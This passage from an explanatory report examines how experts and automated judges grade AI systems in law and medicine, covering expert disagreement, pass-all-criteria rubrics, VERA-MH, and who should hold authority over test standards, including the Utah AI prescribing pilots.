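The effect of length, *L*, is 13.3 percentage points and the effect of everything else, *Q*, is 7.0, so about two-thirds of the advantage over a coin toss was related to length. With equal lengths, lawyers would choose the excellent version about 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. However, the two figures come from different sets of comparisons, and length may have affected the rubric scores too.

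The length effect may not be entirely bias. A longer memo may discuss an exception that a shorter one leaves out, and rewriting the weaker version may have improved it. But it is no longer clear that preferences identified the order of quality so much better than rubrics did.

Another reason for doubt is that lawyers with at least 20 years in practice preferred the intended better version only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The more experienced lawyers may have been less careful or disagreed with the researchers about what makes legal work excellent. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience had reviewed the method and considered the differences between the versions realistic, but that is one person's opinion.

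Another objection is that all six qualities rose and fell together, whereas real work might be thorough but unclear. The researchers also generated versions with mixed strengths and had GPT-5.4 grade 1,500 pairs. It chose the version intended to be better 58% of the time with preferences and 45% with rubrics, a similar advantage for preferences. Lawyers did not grade these mixed versions.

A more basic limitation of preferences is that they rank documents without establishing whether any of them should pass. If two contracts both omit a clause the client needs, a lawyer can still say which is better, but both should fail. One solution would be to compare each document with one that lawyers consider just good enough. Nagl notes that researchers have not yet tested comparisons with a fixed reference and a reason for each criterion.

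### When every criterion must be met

In Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, lawyers write detailed criteria, model judges check the work against them, and a system passes a task only if its work meets every one. This makes sense for legal work, since a client can't use a contract with one disastrous clause even if the rest is good. But it makes the result very sensitive to the number of criteria and to small errors by the judge.

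Suppose a task has 60 criteria, and a system meets each one independently with a probability of 0.95. It will meet 95% of the criteria on average but pass, which requires meeting all 60, only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). BigLaw Bench rubrics in Yang and colleagues' study had between 2 and 26 criteria, so the same system would pass 90% of the time on the shortest rubric and 26% on the longest. Whoever splits one requirement into five smaller ones also changes the pass threshold, perhaps without intending to.

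Real mistakes are rarely independent. A system that misreads a contract may fail ten criteria at once and then meet every criterion on the next task. If it met all the criteria on half of its tasks and 90% of them on the other half, it would still average 95% but pass about half of its tasks. A low pass rate can therefore mean frequent small omissions or occasional serious misunderstandings, and a developer needs the results for each criterion to tell which.

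The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that the work meets, flawless work will pass 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰). If it wrongly fails 5%, flawless work will pass 4.6% of the time, the same rate as the first system with a perfect judge.

An error rate of 1% is optimistic. Nagl reports figures from Legal Research Bench, another test with yes-or-no criteria written by lawyers. Automated judges from three providers agreed with the majority verdict of three lawyers with kappas of 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.64 among the lawyers themselves. If the judge and the lawyers each considered 80% of the criteria met, a kappa of 0.72 would mean they disagreed on about 9% of them. Some of those disagreements would be the lawyers' mistakes, but a few mistakes by the judge would be enough to fail a flawless document.

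Lenient and strict errors can also cancel out in the pass rate. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that the first system meets and wrongly accepts 20% of those it misses. The chance of passing each criterion is then 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.9505, and the system passes 4.8% of tasks. Only about half of the work that passes is actually flawless, but an evaluator who compared only the pass rates would think the judge was excellent, because the correct rate is 4.6%.

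Lawyers could recheck work that failed on only one or two criteria, which would correct many of the judge's unfair failures with little effort. But this would not catch a nonexistent provision that the judge had accepted, so they would need to recheck some of the passes too.

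## What counts as failure when the experts disagree?

Most comparisons between experts and automated judges treat the experts' verdict as the standard. But experts often disagree about the same reply, and someone then has to decide whose verdict counts. Sometimes the experts disagree because the test leaves out information, which its author can add. In other cases they want different things from the system, and more careful grading won't resolve the disagreement.

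### How often do physicians disagree?

HealthBench, the medical benchmark with physician-written criteria, includes physicians' verdicts on chatbot replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. Each case consisted of a conversation, a reply and one criterion, and usually two physicians decided whether the reply met the criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

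Physicians considered the criterion met 77% of the time. Two graders who answered at random in that proportion would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians disagreed on about 22.5%, so their kappa was only about 0.36 (1 − 0.225/0.354).

One possible explanation is that some physicians are stricter than others. To test this, the researchers counted each verdict as 1 (met) or 0 (not met) and treated it as a sum:

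verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

They then calculated how much each part contributed to the variance, which measures how much the verdicts differ. The physician's share was only 2.4%. It would have been large if some physicians had passed nearly everything and others almost nothing. The criterion's share was 15.8%, because replies meet some criteria more often than others. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Excluding the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns reduced the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

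Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% as disagreement specific to each case, but it also includes real differences between replies. If one reply clearly meets a criterion and another clearly doesn't, the physicians can agree on both, and the difference between the replies still counts toward the 81.8%.

A rough calculation separates disagreement between physicians from differences between replies. When two physicians disagree, the variance of their verdicts is 0.5, and when they agree it is 0. They disagree on about 22% of cases, so the average is 0.11, or 61% of the total variance of 0.181. After subtracting the criterion's share, about 23% is left for differences between replies that the physicians agreed on. Disagreement is still the largest part, but smaller than 81.8%.

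The disputed cases were also hard to identify in advance. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, a program using features such as length and wording would pick the disputed one only 58% of the time. Programs that compared the meaning of the texts did no better than chance. A team that wants to find the disputed cases therefore needs at least two experts to grade the cases.

### Disagreement that a test's author can prevent

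Physicians had separately labelled some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Some lacked information or were ambiguously worded, while others involved questions that medicine itself has not settled. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement on 8,526 of these cases:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
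| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed 28% of the time when information was missing and 13.2% of the time when there was no uncertainty, so missing information multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.55. Real medical ambiguity made almost no difference. One plausible reason is that physicians can agree that a reply should admit the evidence is unclear, but when a user leaves out their age or medicines, each physician may imagine a different patient.

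The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Still, if physicians had disagreed no more often on cases with missing information than on cases without uncertainty, the overall disagreement rate for the labelled cases would have fallen from about 19% to 13%. Adding the missing information could reduce disagreement by less than this, because these cases may also differ in other ways.

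Authors shouldn't always add missing information. The vomiting patient who doesn't mention having diabetes is a useful test because a good chatbot has to ask. In such cases, the author can specify what the reply should do, such as ask about long-term illness before recommending home care.

Even then, experts can disagree about whether a reply did enough. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations. Two independent clinicians judged whether 50 replies recognised the gap, for example by asking a question or expressing suitable uncertainty. One clinician passed 52% of the replies and the other passed 70%. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.47. Some test cases were poor because the shortened message could still be answered or was only a request for help with a text.

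These results also make it harder to say whether an automated judge is lenient. Grok 4.3 passed 66% of the same replies, so it was more lenient than one clinician and slightly stricter than the other.

### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Missing information can't explain every disagreement. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including potential harm, empathy and whether the model made its limits clear. They first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together.

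The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on which quality was scored. Researchers commonly consider anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to 0.223–0.556.

Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, although the average deviation was slightly higher for replies about hallucinations (0.602 points) than for those about suicide (0.598) or self-harm (0.566). The average for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder was 0.461. These differences are small on a five-point scale, but seven of the ten most disputed replies were about suicide or self-harm.

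In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities:

| Psychiatrist | Main concern | Average of all scores | Average for clear limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the reply could hurt someone | 4.19 | 3.82 |
| B | Whether the person would go on to seek help | 3.76 | 3.54 |
| C | Whether the reply suits the person's culture and circumstances | 3.64 | 2.13 |

Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat and never try again. The sharpest dispute was about the model's limits. C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4.

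Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were following coherent clinical philosophies rather than making mistakes. The scores for clear limits support this, since C applied the same rule almost every time and could explain it. But the rubric probably contributed to the disagreement. A score of 4 required both "a clear role statement" and a recommendation of professional care when necessary, so a reply with only the second had no obvious score. With two separate yes-or-no questions, the psychiatrists might have agreed on what the reply contained and disagreed openly about whether the reminder was necessary.

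C was also not always the strictest. Without the scores for clear limits, C's average would have been 3.85, slightly above B's 3.79. On the harm scales, 5 meant no foreseeable harm, and C gave the highest scores of the three. These scores mean that C saw the least danger in the replies, although the paper interprets them as showing that C saw more.

The study has other limits. Each philosophy had a single representative, and all three psychiatrists had trained in the United States. They saw one reply at a time, with no conversation history, and had to imagine who was receiving it. The interviews took place after the scoring, so some explanations may have been rationalisations. No psychiatrist scored the same reply twice, so there is no way to tell how consistent each one was. Jafari and colleagues present their results as proof that such disagreement can occur, and a panel of three can't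 show how common it is.

### How VERA-MH narrowed its rubric

Clinicians agreed much more closely in tests of *VERA-MH*, Spring Health's safety evaluation for mental health chatbots. A language model plays a user who may be at risk of suicide, and an automated judge rates the chatbot's replies.

*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes a first attempt in which 15 clinicians rated a chatbot's behaviour in a small set of early conversations. Pairs of clinicians gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time. The automated judge was much more lenient than the clinicians, giving the top rating, "Best Practice", 88% of the time, compared with their 46%. The clinicians gave the most serious rating, "Actively Damaging", 7% of the time, but the judge never did.

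The team then made the task more specific. The rubric covers only whether the chatbot responds safely to suicide risk, not whether it makes anyone feel better. It has five parts: detecting possible risk, confirming it, guiding the person to human help, being supportive, and respecting the limits of AI. The judge now answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, instead of reading the whole rubric and choosing a rating.

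The questions in each part of the rubric run from the most to the least serious fault. One such fault is never asking about suicidal thoughts when there are signs of risk. The judge stops at the first fault, gives that part the corresponding rating and moves on to the next part. The chatbot earns "Best Practice" only if the judge finds no fault. Developers can also see which behaviour caused the failure.

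Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested an earlier version of this design on 90 simulated conversations. Six trained clinicians rated the conversations on a 30-item form, with three clinicians per conversation. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating in 336 of 450 instances.

As the judge, GPT-4o reached an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority verdict. Counting it as one more rater, which is fairer than comparing it with a majority, left the overall alpha almost unchanged at 0.76. Agreement was weaker on the failures that matter most, with the judge missing 15% to 23% of the clinicians' majority ratings of "High Potential for Harm", depending on the model.

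### Better judgment or easier questions?

Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 57% of ratings in the first attempt and on 17% (229 of 1,350) in the later study, which used a narrower rubric. The narrower rubric may have helped the clinicians judge better, or it may have given them easier questions. But the clinicians also received more training before the later study, and feedback after every 30 conversations. The later group all worked for Spring Health, so they may have shared its approach to managing risk. Nobody has tested the new rubric's effect on its own.

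The yes-or-no format can't be the whole explanation, because HealthBench's physicians also gave yes-or-no verdicts. They disagreed 22.5% of the time, compared with 17% for VERA-MH's clinicians. The gap between HealthBench's kappa of about 0.36 and VERA-MH's alpha of 0.77 is wider because both statistics correct for chance agreement. HealthBench's physicians would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, compared with only 28% for VERA-MH's clinicians, who had four possible ratings and used them all fairly often.

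Asking only for a pass or fail doesn't necessarily help an automated judge either. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in children's medicine in which automated judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When the judges had to choose between pass and fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe.

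Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that a team writing a rubric may keep only the criteria that are easy to grade, and recommend publishing those it considered and dropped. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) studied AI tools that advise patients how urgently they need care. In one of its two sets of ratings, clinicians differed by at least three points on a six-point scale in 5 of 40 cases for prudence and 3 of 40 for the safety of the advice, but never by that much on clarity, fluency or medical jargon. A team that dropped the most disputed criteria would improve its agreement figures but lose much of its safety test.

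VERA-MH kept some difficult questions in its rubric. Clinicians disagreed most often, on 34% of ratings, about whether the chatbot properly guided the user to human help. Across the whole rubric, the most common disagreement was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", the two ends of the scale. Because a single serious fault determines the rating, two clinicians who agree on everything else can give opposite ratings.

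The narrower rubric mainly moved judgment from the graders to the people who wrote it. They decided that failing to ask about suicidal thoughts has a high potential for harm, and graders only have to check whether it happened. An advantage is that critics can see the rule and argue against it, and the team did invite public comments. But close agreement on whether a chatbot broke a rule is no evidence that the rule is right. Better evidence would come from clinicians at other organisations who judged the same conversations without the rubric, or from what happened to real users. Bentley and colleagues recommend further tests with outside clinicians and real conversations.

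### What to do with a split verdict

Belli and colleagues print part of a simulated conversation that shows why it matters how a team handles disagreement. The user can't sleep, thinks it would be easier not to be here and says they have no plan. The chatbot responds warmly and gives a crisis line number. When the user objects that calling would waste the counsellors' time, the chatbot says it wouldn't, but doesn't suggest another step. In the printed part, it never asks directly about suicidal thoughts or explicitly says it is an AI.

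Suppose the pass mark is 4, and three psychiatrists with the priorities of A, B and C score the chatbot 4, 4 and 2. A sees a crisis line and nothing harmful, B thinks the user might keep talking, and C objects that the chatbot never explained its limits.

The average is 3.3, so the chatbot fails, although two of the three psychiatrists would pass it. Scores of 4, 3 and 3 would give the same average for a mediocre reply that nobody strongly objected to. Jafari and colleagues argue that an average like this represents no psychiatrist's judgment and that choosing to average is a policy decision, even if it looks like neutral arithmetic.

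Averaging is more useful when the differences are random, and experts can be inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. Neither the HealthBench data nor the psychiatrists' study includes repeated ratings, but a team could collect them cheaply by asking its experts to regrade some conversations a few weeks later. Averaging will help if the experts contradict themselves, but it will hide a real difference of opinion if they repeat their verdicts and still disagree with each other.

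With a majority vote, the chatbot passes by two to one. But the result depends on who is on the panel. If a second psychiatrist who shared C's view replaced A, the chatbot would fail. In Afrasyab's study, Afrasyab was the third rater and agreed with the stricter clinician on 47 of the 50 replies, so the majority passed 54%. A third rater who agreed as closely with the other clinician would have raised the figure to close to 70%.

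A team could instead require every grader to pass a reply, in which case C's objection alone would fail the chatbot. Afrasyab tried this rule with four automated judges. Requiring all four to approve, rather than only two, halved the number of replies that the judges passed but the stricter clinician failed, from 16 to 8. But the number that the judges failed and the more lenient clinician passed rose from 3 to 9. The sample had only 50 replies, so these numbers are a rough guide, but they show that a rule can be safer by one clinician's standard and unfair by another's.

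Adjudication works best when the dispute is about facts. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend adjudicating disagreements in which one grader must be mistaken, such as whether a note includes an emergency instruction, and keeping the disagreement on record when clinicians can reasonably differ. Rereading the conversation can establish whether the chatbot gave a crisis number or asked about suicidal thoughts, but not whether it needed to remind the user that it was an AI.

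Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped their psychiatrists, since someone would have had to abandon a philosophy or give in to the group. Psychiatrist B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." The researchers didn't try adjudication, so their view is untested. A senior clinician can still settle a case when a service needs an answer, as the clinical lead could have done in the Kenyan dispute over vaginal bleeding. That decision sets a policy, and the team should record it as one and keep the original ratings.

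Published clinical guidelines give graders a shared standard, but graders still have to interpret them. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a suggestion that relying on expert opinion instead of guidelines may increase disagreement. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study of 124 consultations in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

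There is also no universal guideline on what a chatbot must do about suicide risk, as Bentley and colleagues acknowledge. Their rubric combines guidelines written for clinicians with research, professional advice and public comments. If the chatbot in the example never asked a direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts, it would receive "High Potential for Harm" for confirming risk, whatever its rating for guiding the user to help. A clinician might consider the question unnecessary because the user had already mentioned the thoughts and denied having a plan, but would know which rule to challenge.

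The last option is to report each school's verdict separately. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they begin and labelling their ratings with it. The chatbot in the example would then pass on immediate safety and engagement but fail on explaining its limits. A crisis service could give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. Choosing those weights is harder for the developer of a general chatbot, who doesn't know whether the next user will be curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger.

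Separate verdicts preserve the most information, but they make it easy for a developer to publish only the most favourable one. With only one psychiatrist per school, a verdict labelled "safety first" may reflect little more than that person's habits. The labels would mean little unless several experts from each school rated the same conversations and agreed more with one another than with experts from the other schools.

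## Who should hold which decision?

When experts on a panel disagree, someone has to choose whether to average their judgments, take a vote or report separate verdicts. Someone also has to decide who makes each of the five decisions behind a test result. Experts, automated judges, developers, regulators and users all have a reasonable claim to some of these decisions, but the best argument for each rarely justifies control over all five.

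### The case for experts

In *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)*, Gren and Dobslaw (2026) propose giving domain experts "ultimate authority" over quality standards in their field. Technical teams would help but could not overrule an expert on whether an answer is right.

They mainly argue that experts have tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to write down. A chatbot for questions about financial regulation might find the right documents and summarise them well, but a specialist would notice that it left out a caveat any practitioner would include. A personnel department might want some answers, even accurate ones, always to come with advice to consult a person. Developers can't find such requirements in a specification if nobody has written them down.

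Professional responsibility is another argument for giving domain experts a say. The American College of Physicians (2026) made a version of it in a letter about a Utah programme that lets AI renew prescriptions, urging the state's medical licensing board to preserve physician oversight. The same reasoning applies to tests, because a clinician responsible for patients who use a chatbot has good reason to want a say in what it must never tell them.

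In Gren and Dobslaw's framework, experts define what the system should do, maintain the documents it relies on, test it and monitor it after release. During testing, an AI generator suggests situations to test, and the expert accepts them or adds others. For a program that records new patients' details, it might suggest patients with several insurers or children whose parents are divorced. The system usually needs three to five rounds of changes to satisfy the experts. After release, every problem found becomes a new test case, so coverage doesn't depend only on what the experts and the generator thought of at the start.

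Gren and Dobslaw base this on their experience with early projects and don't measure whether the framework finds more failures than other methods. They also admit that few specialists know how to maintain a set of tests. They recommend hiring some who do, and building tools that need no code.

For experts, lack of time may be a bigger obstacle than lack of skill. The teaching consultants who helped evaluate InstructAI were supposed to rate its conversations, but the work was so tedious that the developers took it over. If experts have formal authority but no time to use it, someone else will make the decisions.

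Giving experts authority also doesn't settle which of them is right. Gren and Dobslaw found that senior experts often interpreted the same company policy differently. Their framework requires the experts to agree on an interpretation before testing, unless one person is clearly in charge of the subject. This is reasonable for a policy on parental leave, because the company can choose a rule. Agreement would be harder for the three psychiatrists who disagreed about what a chatbot must tell a suicidal user, since no employer can settle that question for the profession.

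### The case for automated judges

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) attributes the popularity of automated judges to their performance, low cost and ability to grade large numbers of answers. HealthBench, for example, has roughly 48,000 criteria. If a physician needed one minute for each, grading a single model would take 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. A developer who wants to repeat the test after every change can't rely on physicians to do all the grading.

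Experts can keep most of their authority even if a judge decides single cases. They can write the criteria and compare the judge's verdicts with their own before the test, or train the judge on their scores, as Buckley and colleagues did. But the judge may later stop agreeing with them.

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave language models the same questions about legal eligibility in March and April 2026. On one set of 68 questions, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from about 10% to 1.5%, with no announcement or change to the model's name. If an automated judge improved in a similar way and noticed more errors, a chatbot's score could fall even though its answers were as good as before.

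A small change to the judge's instructions can matter even more. Simpson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With a standard prompt that included worked examples, it answered "yes" for 304 of 308 clauses. Removing the examples raised its accuracy on half of these clauses from 54% to 93%. An automated judge does a similar task when it decides whether a reply meets a criterion, so whoever writes its prompt can influence the result as much as the expert who wrote the criterion.

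Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, whose product applies legal rules without a language model, so they have an interest in showing that models are unreliable. But their test questions and results are public. A team can easily remedy the problem by keeping 100 expert-graded answers and having the judge regrade them before each new test.

Chehbouni and colleagues want teams to disclose much more about their judges, and provide 45 questions on five "cards" about how a team designed and checked its judge. A team has to report which version of a model it used and when, how it calculated the final score, and whose values the criteria reflect. It also has to say whether it changed the criteria after adjusting the judge. The InstructAI developers would have had to answer yes if they replaced criteria on which nearly every response received a perfect score.

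The cards would help outsiders see who made a decision, but they don't determine who should make it. None of the 45 questions is about who can overrule the judge. Chehbouni and colleagues developed the cards from earlier research and report no trial with evaluation teams, so it is uncertain whether filling them in improves tests or just adds paperwork.

### How to use 200 expert reviews

Suppose an automated judge grades 1,000 answers and fails 200 of them. The team has time for 200 expert reviews, which take 20 hours at six minutes each. If the experts spend all their reviews on the 200 failures, where most of the bad answers should be, nobody will check the 800 answers that the judge passed.

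The team instead chooses 100 failures and 100 passes at random:

| Judge's verdict | Answers | Experts check | Experts fail | Estimated real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 200 | 100 | 70 | 140 |
| Pass | 800 | 100 | 6 | 48 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 76 | 188 |

The experts confirm 70% of the failures they check, which suggests that about 140 of the 200 are real. They also fail 6% of the passes they check. Since the judge passed 800 answers, it probably missed about 48 failures:

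200 × 0.70 + 800 × 0.06 = 188

If the experts had checked only the answers the judge marked as failures, they would have confirmed about 140 bad answers instead of finding 76. The review would have looked more productive, but the experts would not have found the 48 failures the judge missed.

The totals are misleading too. The judge wrongly failed about 60 good answers and caught only about 74% of the bad ones (140/188). These errors nearly cancel out, so the total it failed, 200, is close to the estimated 188 bad answers.

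The estimate of 48 is rough because it depends on only six answers. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 to 100. The calculation also assumes the experts are right, but a second expert might disagree with some of their verdicts.

The sample of passes has to be random. If the experts pick answers that look suspicious, they may find more failures, but the team can't assume that the other passes fail at the same rate. A random sample can still miss a dangerous answer, because each of the 800 passes has only a one in eight chance of being checked. If 40 of the passes concern emergencies, the experts could read all 40 and use their other 60 checks on a random sample of the remaining 760. The team would then add the failures found among the 40 to an estimate for the 760.

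An organisation can declare that its physicians have the final word, but if they read only the answers the judge failed, the judge's verdicts on the other 800 are final. Whoever sets the review budget therefore helps decide how much authority the experts have.

### What developers know that experts don't

Developers have a good claim to some decisions because they can see the whole system. In Kenya, a clinician could tell from a transcript that a patient had not received help, but only someone who could inspect the routing software could find out that it had closed the session.

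Zhou recommends testing three layers of a product separately: the guardrails that enforce its policies, the software that manages the language model, and the application around them. Zhou adds that a product can change without any visible change to its own code, for example when the company that supplies the model updates it or when someone edits the documents it searches. Developers are often the first to know about such a change, so they are well placed to decide when to repeat a test.

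Some failures also have little to do with whether an answer is correct. Zhou gives the example of an assistant that should only answer questions about how to use clinical research software. If a user asks for a diagnosis, a medically sound reply could still break the law or the organisation's rules. A physician who grades only medical accuracy would pass it. The organisation offering the assistant has to decide what the assistant is for and tell the graders.

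These arguments don't support letting developers decide whether medical or legal advice is correct, and Zhou doesn't propose that. Developers may also have a deadline or a product to sell, which gives them a reason to prefer a lenient standard. *Harden and Catch* has the person who made a code change decide, which suits ordinary software better because that person at least knows what the change was supposed to do.

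### Expert tests for rules written by a model

Aethis's product divides the decisions between all of these parties. It determines whether someone is eligible for, for example, citizenship or an insurance payment. A language model reads the law and writes it as formal rules. Specialists write test cases, each with an applicant's details and the expected outcome, which is eligible, ineligible or undetermined. A program applies the rules to every case, and the company can't put the rules into use until they produce all the expected outcomes.

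The experts only need to know what should happen to a particular applicant. They don't have to read the rules, which resemble computer code. Specialists who used Fit had a similar job, except that programmers rather than a language model wrote the code.

Simpson and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an invented law on spacecraft crews. Applicants need at least 500 flight hours and a licence (*A*). People aged 60 or over (*B*) are exempt, unless the mission is orbital (*C*). Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours (*D*) is always exempt. An applicant therefore meets the requirement if this is true:

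*A* or (*B* and not *C*) or *D*

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies because of *D*. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 applied the law directly to this case three times and got it wrong each time. A program that applies a correctly written rule can't make this mistake.

But the model can write the rule incorrectly, and the experts' tests may not reveal the error. Suppose the model omits the exception for orbital missions and writes "*A* or *B* or *D*". The four conditions have 16 true-or-false combinations. The correct and incorrect rules give different results for only one of them, in which *B* and *C* are true and *A* and *D* are false. An example is a 62-year-old with 300 flight hours who applies for an orbital mission. An expert could write a test for each of the other 15 combinations, and the incorrect rule would pass them all.

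The product gave the expected answer in all 225 benchmark scenarios, but this doesn't show how well expert tests detect such mistakes. The researchers treated rules they had prepared as the correct standard, so the result shows that the product applies rules correctly. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that no independent experts have compared the machine-written rules with authoritative interpretations of the law. Aethis is now trying the product in British immigration cases, where solicitors still make the decisions.

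The method also needs clear facts. A program can compare an age with 60, but someone has to read the mother's message to the hearing chatbot and recognise possible signs of meningitis. A language model can do that, and a program can then apply the rules. On 94 questions about whether evidence was hearsay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 76.6% of the time on its own and 90.4% when it only identified the facts and a program applied the rule. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, the gain was smaller, from 83.0% to 86.2%. The team had refined its instructions using the same questions, so the gains might be smaller on new ones.

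An automated judge can work in a similar way. In VERA-MH, the judge answers narrow questions, and fixed rules turn its answers into a rating. The judge can still misread a reply, but it can't decide on its own that good grammar makes up for dangerous advice.

### When regulators and physicians disagree

Outside rules may bind both experts and developers. In Utah's pilots of AI prescribing, the government shares authority with physicians without giving them the final word. The pilots involve live care rather than tests, so a wrong decision can affect a patient immediately.

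In January 2026, Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. This was the first US programme to authorise autonomous renewals, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which strongly recommended suspending the pilot.

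The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that the board is only advisory and that physicians were still checking every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The state's Office of AI Policy keeps "absolute authority" to change or cancel the pilot if it doesn't meet safety benchmarks. Several medical professionals reviewed the plan before the pilot began, and many of their suggestions were included. Physicians could therefore influence the safeguards but could not stop the pilot.

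The Utah Office of AI Policy can't waive a rule without the agency that regulates the field, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under its *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies that use generative AI must give the office a list of the test cases they used to look for failures, and the office also tests the product itself. This lets the state and its outside reviewers look for situations the company left out.

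When a physician disagrees with Doctronic's AI, reviewers assess the risk with an established scoring procedure. The programme can move to less supervision only after it has shown "consistent safety", but the state's letter gives no number for this. In the letter, the state also invites the board to examine how often the AI and physicians agree, without saying how much agreement would be enough.

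### From 100 patients to weekly samples

A newer Utah pilot goes further and lets AI issue initial prescriptions. Nolla Health's app recommends creams and other topical treatments for adults with acne, based on photographs of their faces and their medical information. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describe three stages of supervision. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. In the last stage, they check only a weekly sample. The pilot ends in October 2027.

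Experts also restrict what the AI can do. It has to choose from treatments approved in advance, can't prescribe tablets and doesn't treat severe acne. These limits reduce the ways it can fail and make its remaining decisions easier to check.

Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, physicians would disagree with up to about four of the first 100. That might be acceptable if they preferred another cream, but not if the app had missed a serious condition. ASCO AI in Oncology reports no rule for how many or what kinds of disagreements would stop the pilot from moving to the next stage.

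If physicians found no serious mistakes among 100 patients in the first stage, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the limit would be about 0.6%. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes the stages in terms of prescriptions instead of patients. If some patients receive several, 100 prescriptions cover fewer than 100 people and provide less evidence.

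The weekly sample contains only prescriptions the AI issued, so it won't show how often the app wrongly turned someone away. Reviewing only one of a judge's two verdicts has the same weakness. The app refers severe or complex cases to a doctor, which makes such mistakes less dangerous, but they could undermine Nolla's aim of helping people who have trouble getting care.

Independence is another concern because one of the physicians overseeing the pilot is Nolla's chief medical adviser. Utah's new pilots also involve outside evaluators, as the title of Stevens (2026), *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, indicates. The state may not have final authority. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needs federal approval.

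A testing team could reduce its supervision of an automated judge in similar stages. Experts would first check every verdict, then review them afterwards, and eventually read only random samples of both passes and failures. The team should return to full review if the judge model or its instructions change, because the earlier checks were of a different judge.

### What affected users can decide

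Regulators are supposed to protect the people who use a system, but those people may also want a say in what counts as failure. Chehbouni and colleagues ask evaluators to consider how a task affects different populations and to consult the evaluation's intended audience while designing the judge. They cite research by Patton and colleagues in which annotators familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with annotators who were not. For some subjects, the most useful expert may be someone with experience of the situation rather than a professional qualification.

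Users are also the best judges of some criteria. A Kenyan patient knows whether she can afford the food a chatbot recommends, and a parent knows whether the advice was clear. But users may like dangerous advice, such as permission to wait until morning. They therefore have a strong claim to decide whether advice is understandable and practical, but not whether it is medically safe.

Published standards can protect users from careless developers and eccentric experts, but they rarely settle every case. NICE's guideline, for example, did not resolve the Kenyan dispute about vaginal bleeding. Someone still has to turn a general rule into a test case and a score.

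### Can criteria change if the law wants them fixed?

The European Union's AI Act largely lets companies choose the criteria, but regulates when they must choose them. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them before they go on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. High-risk systems include those for emergency patient triage and, as Simpson and colleagues mention, some that public authorities use in migration and asylum.

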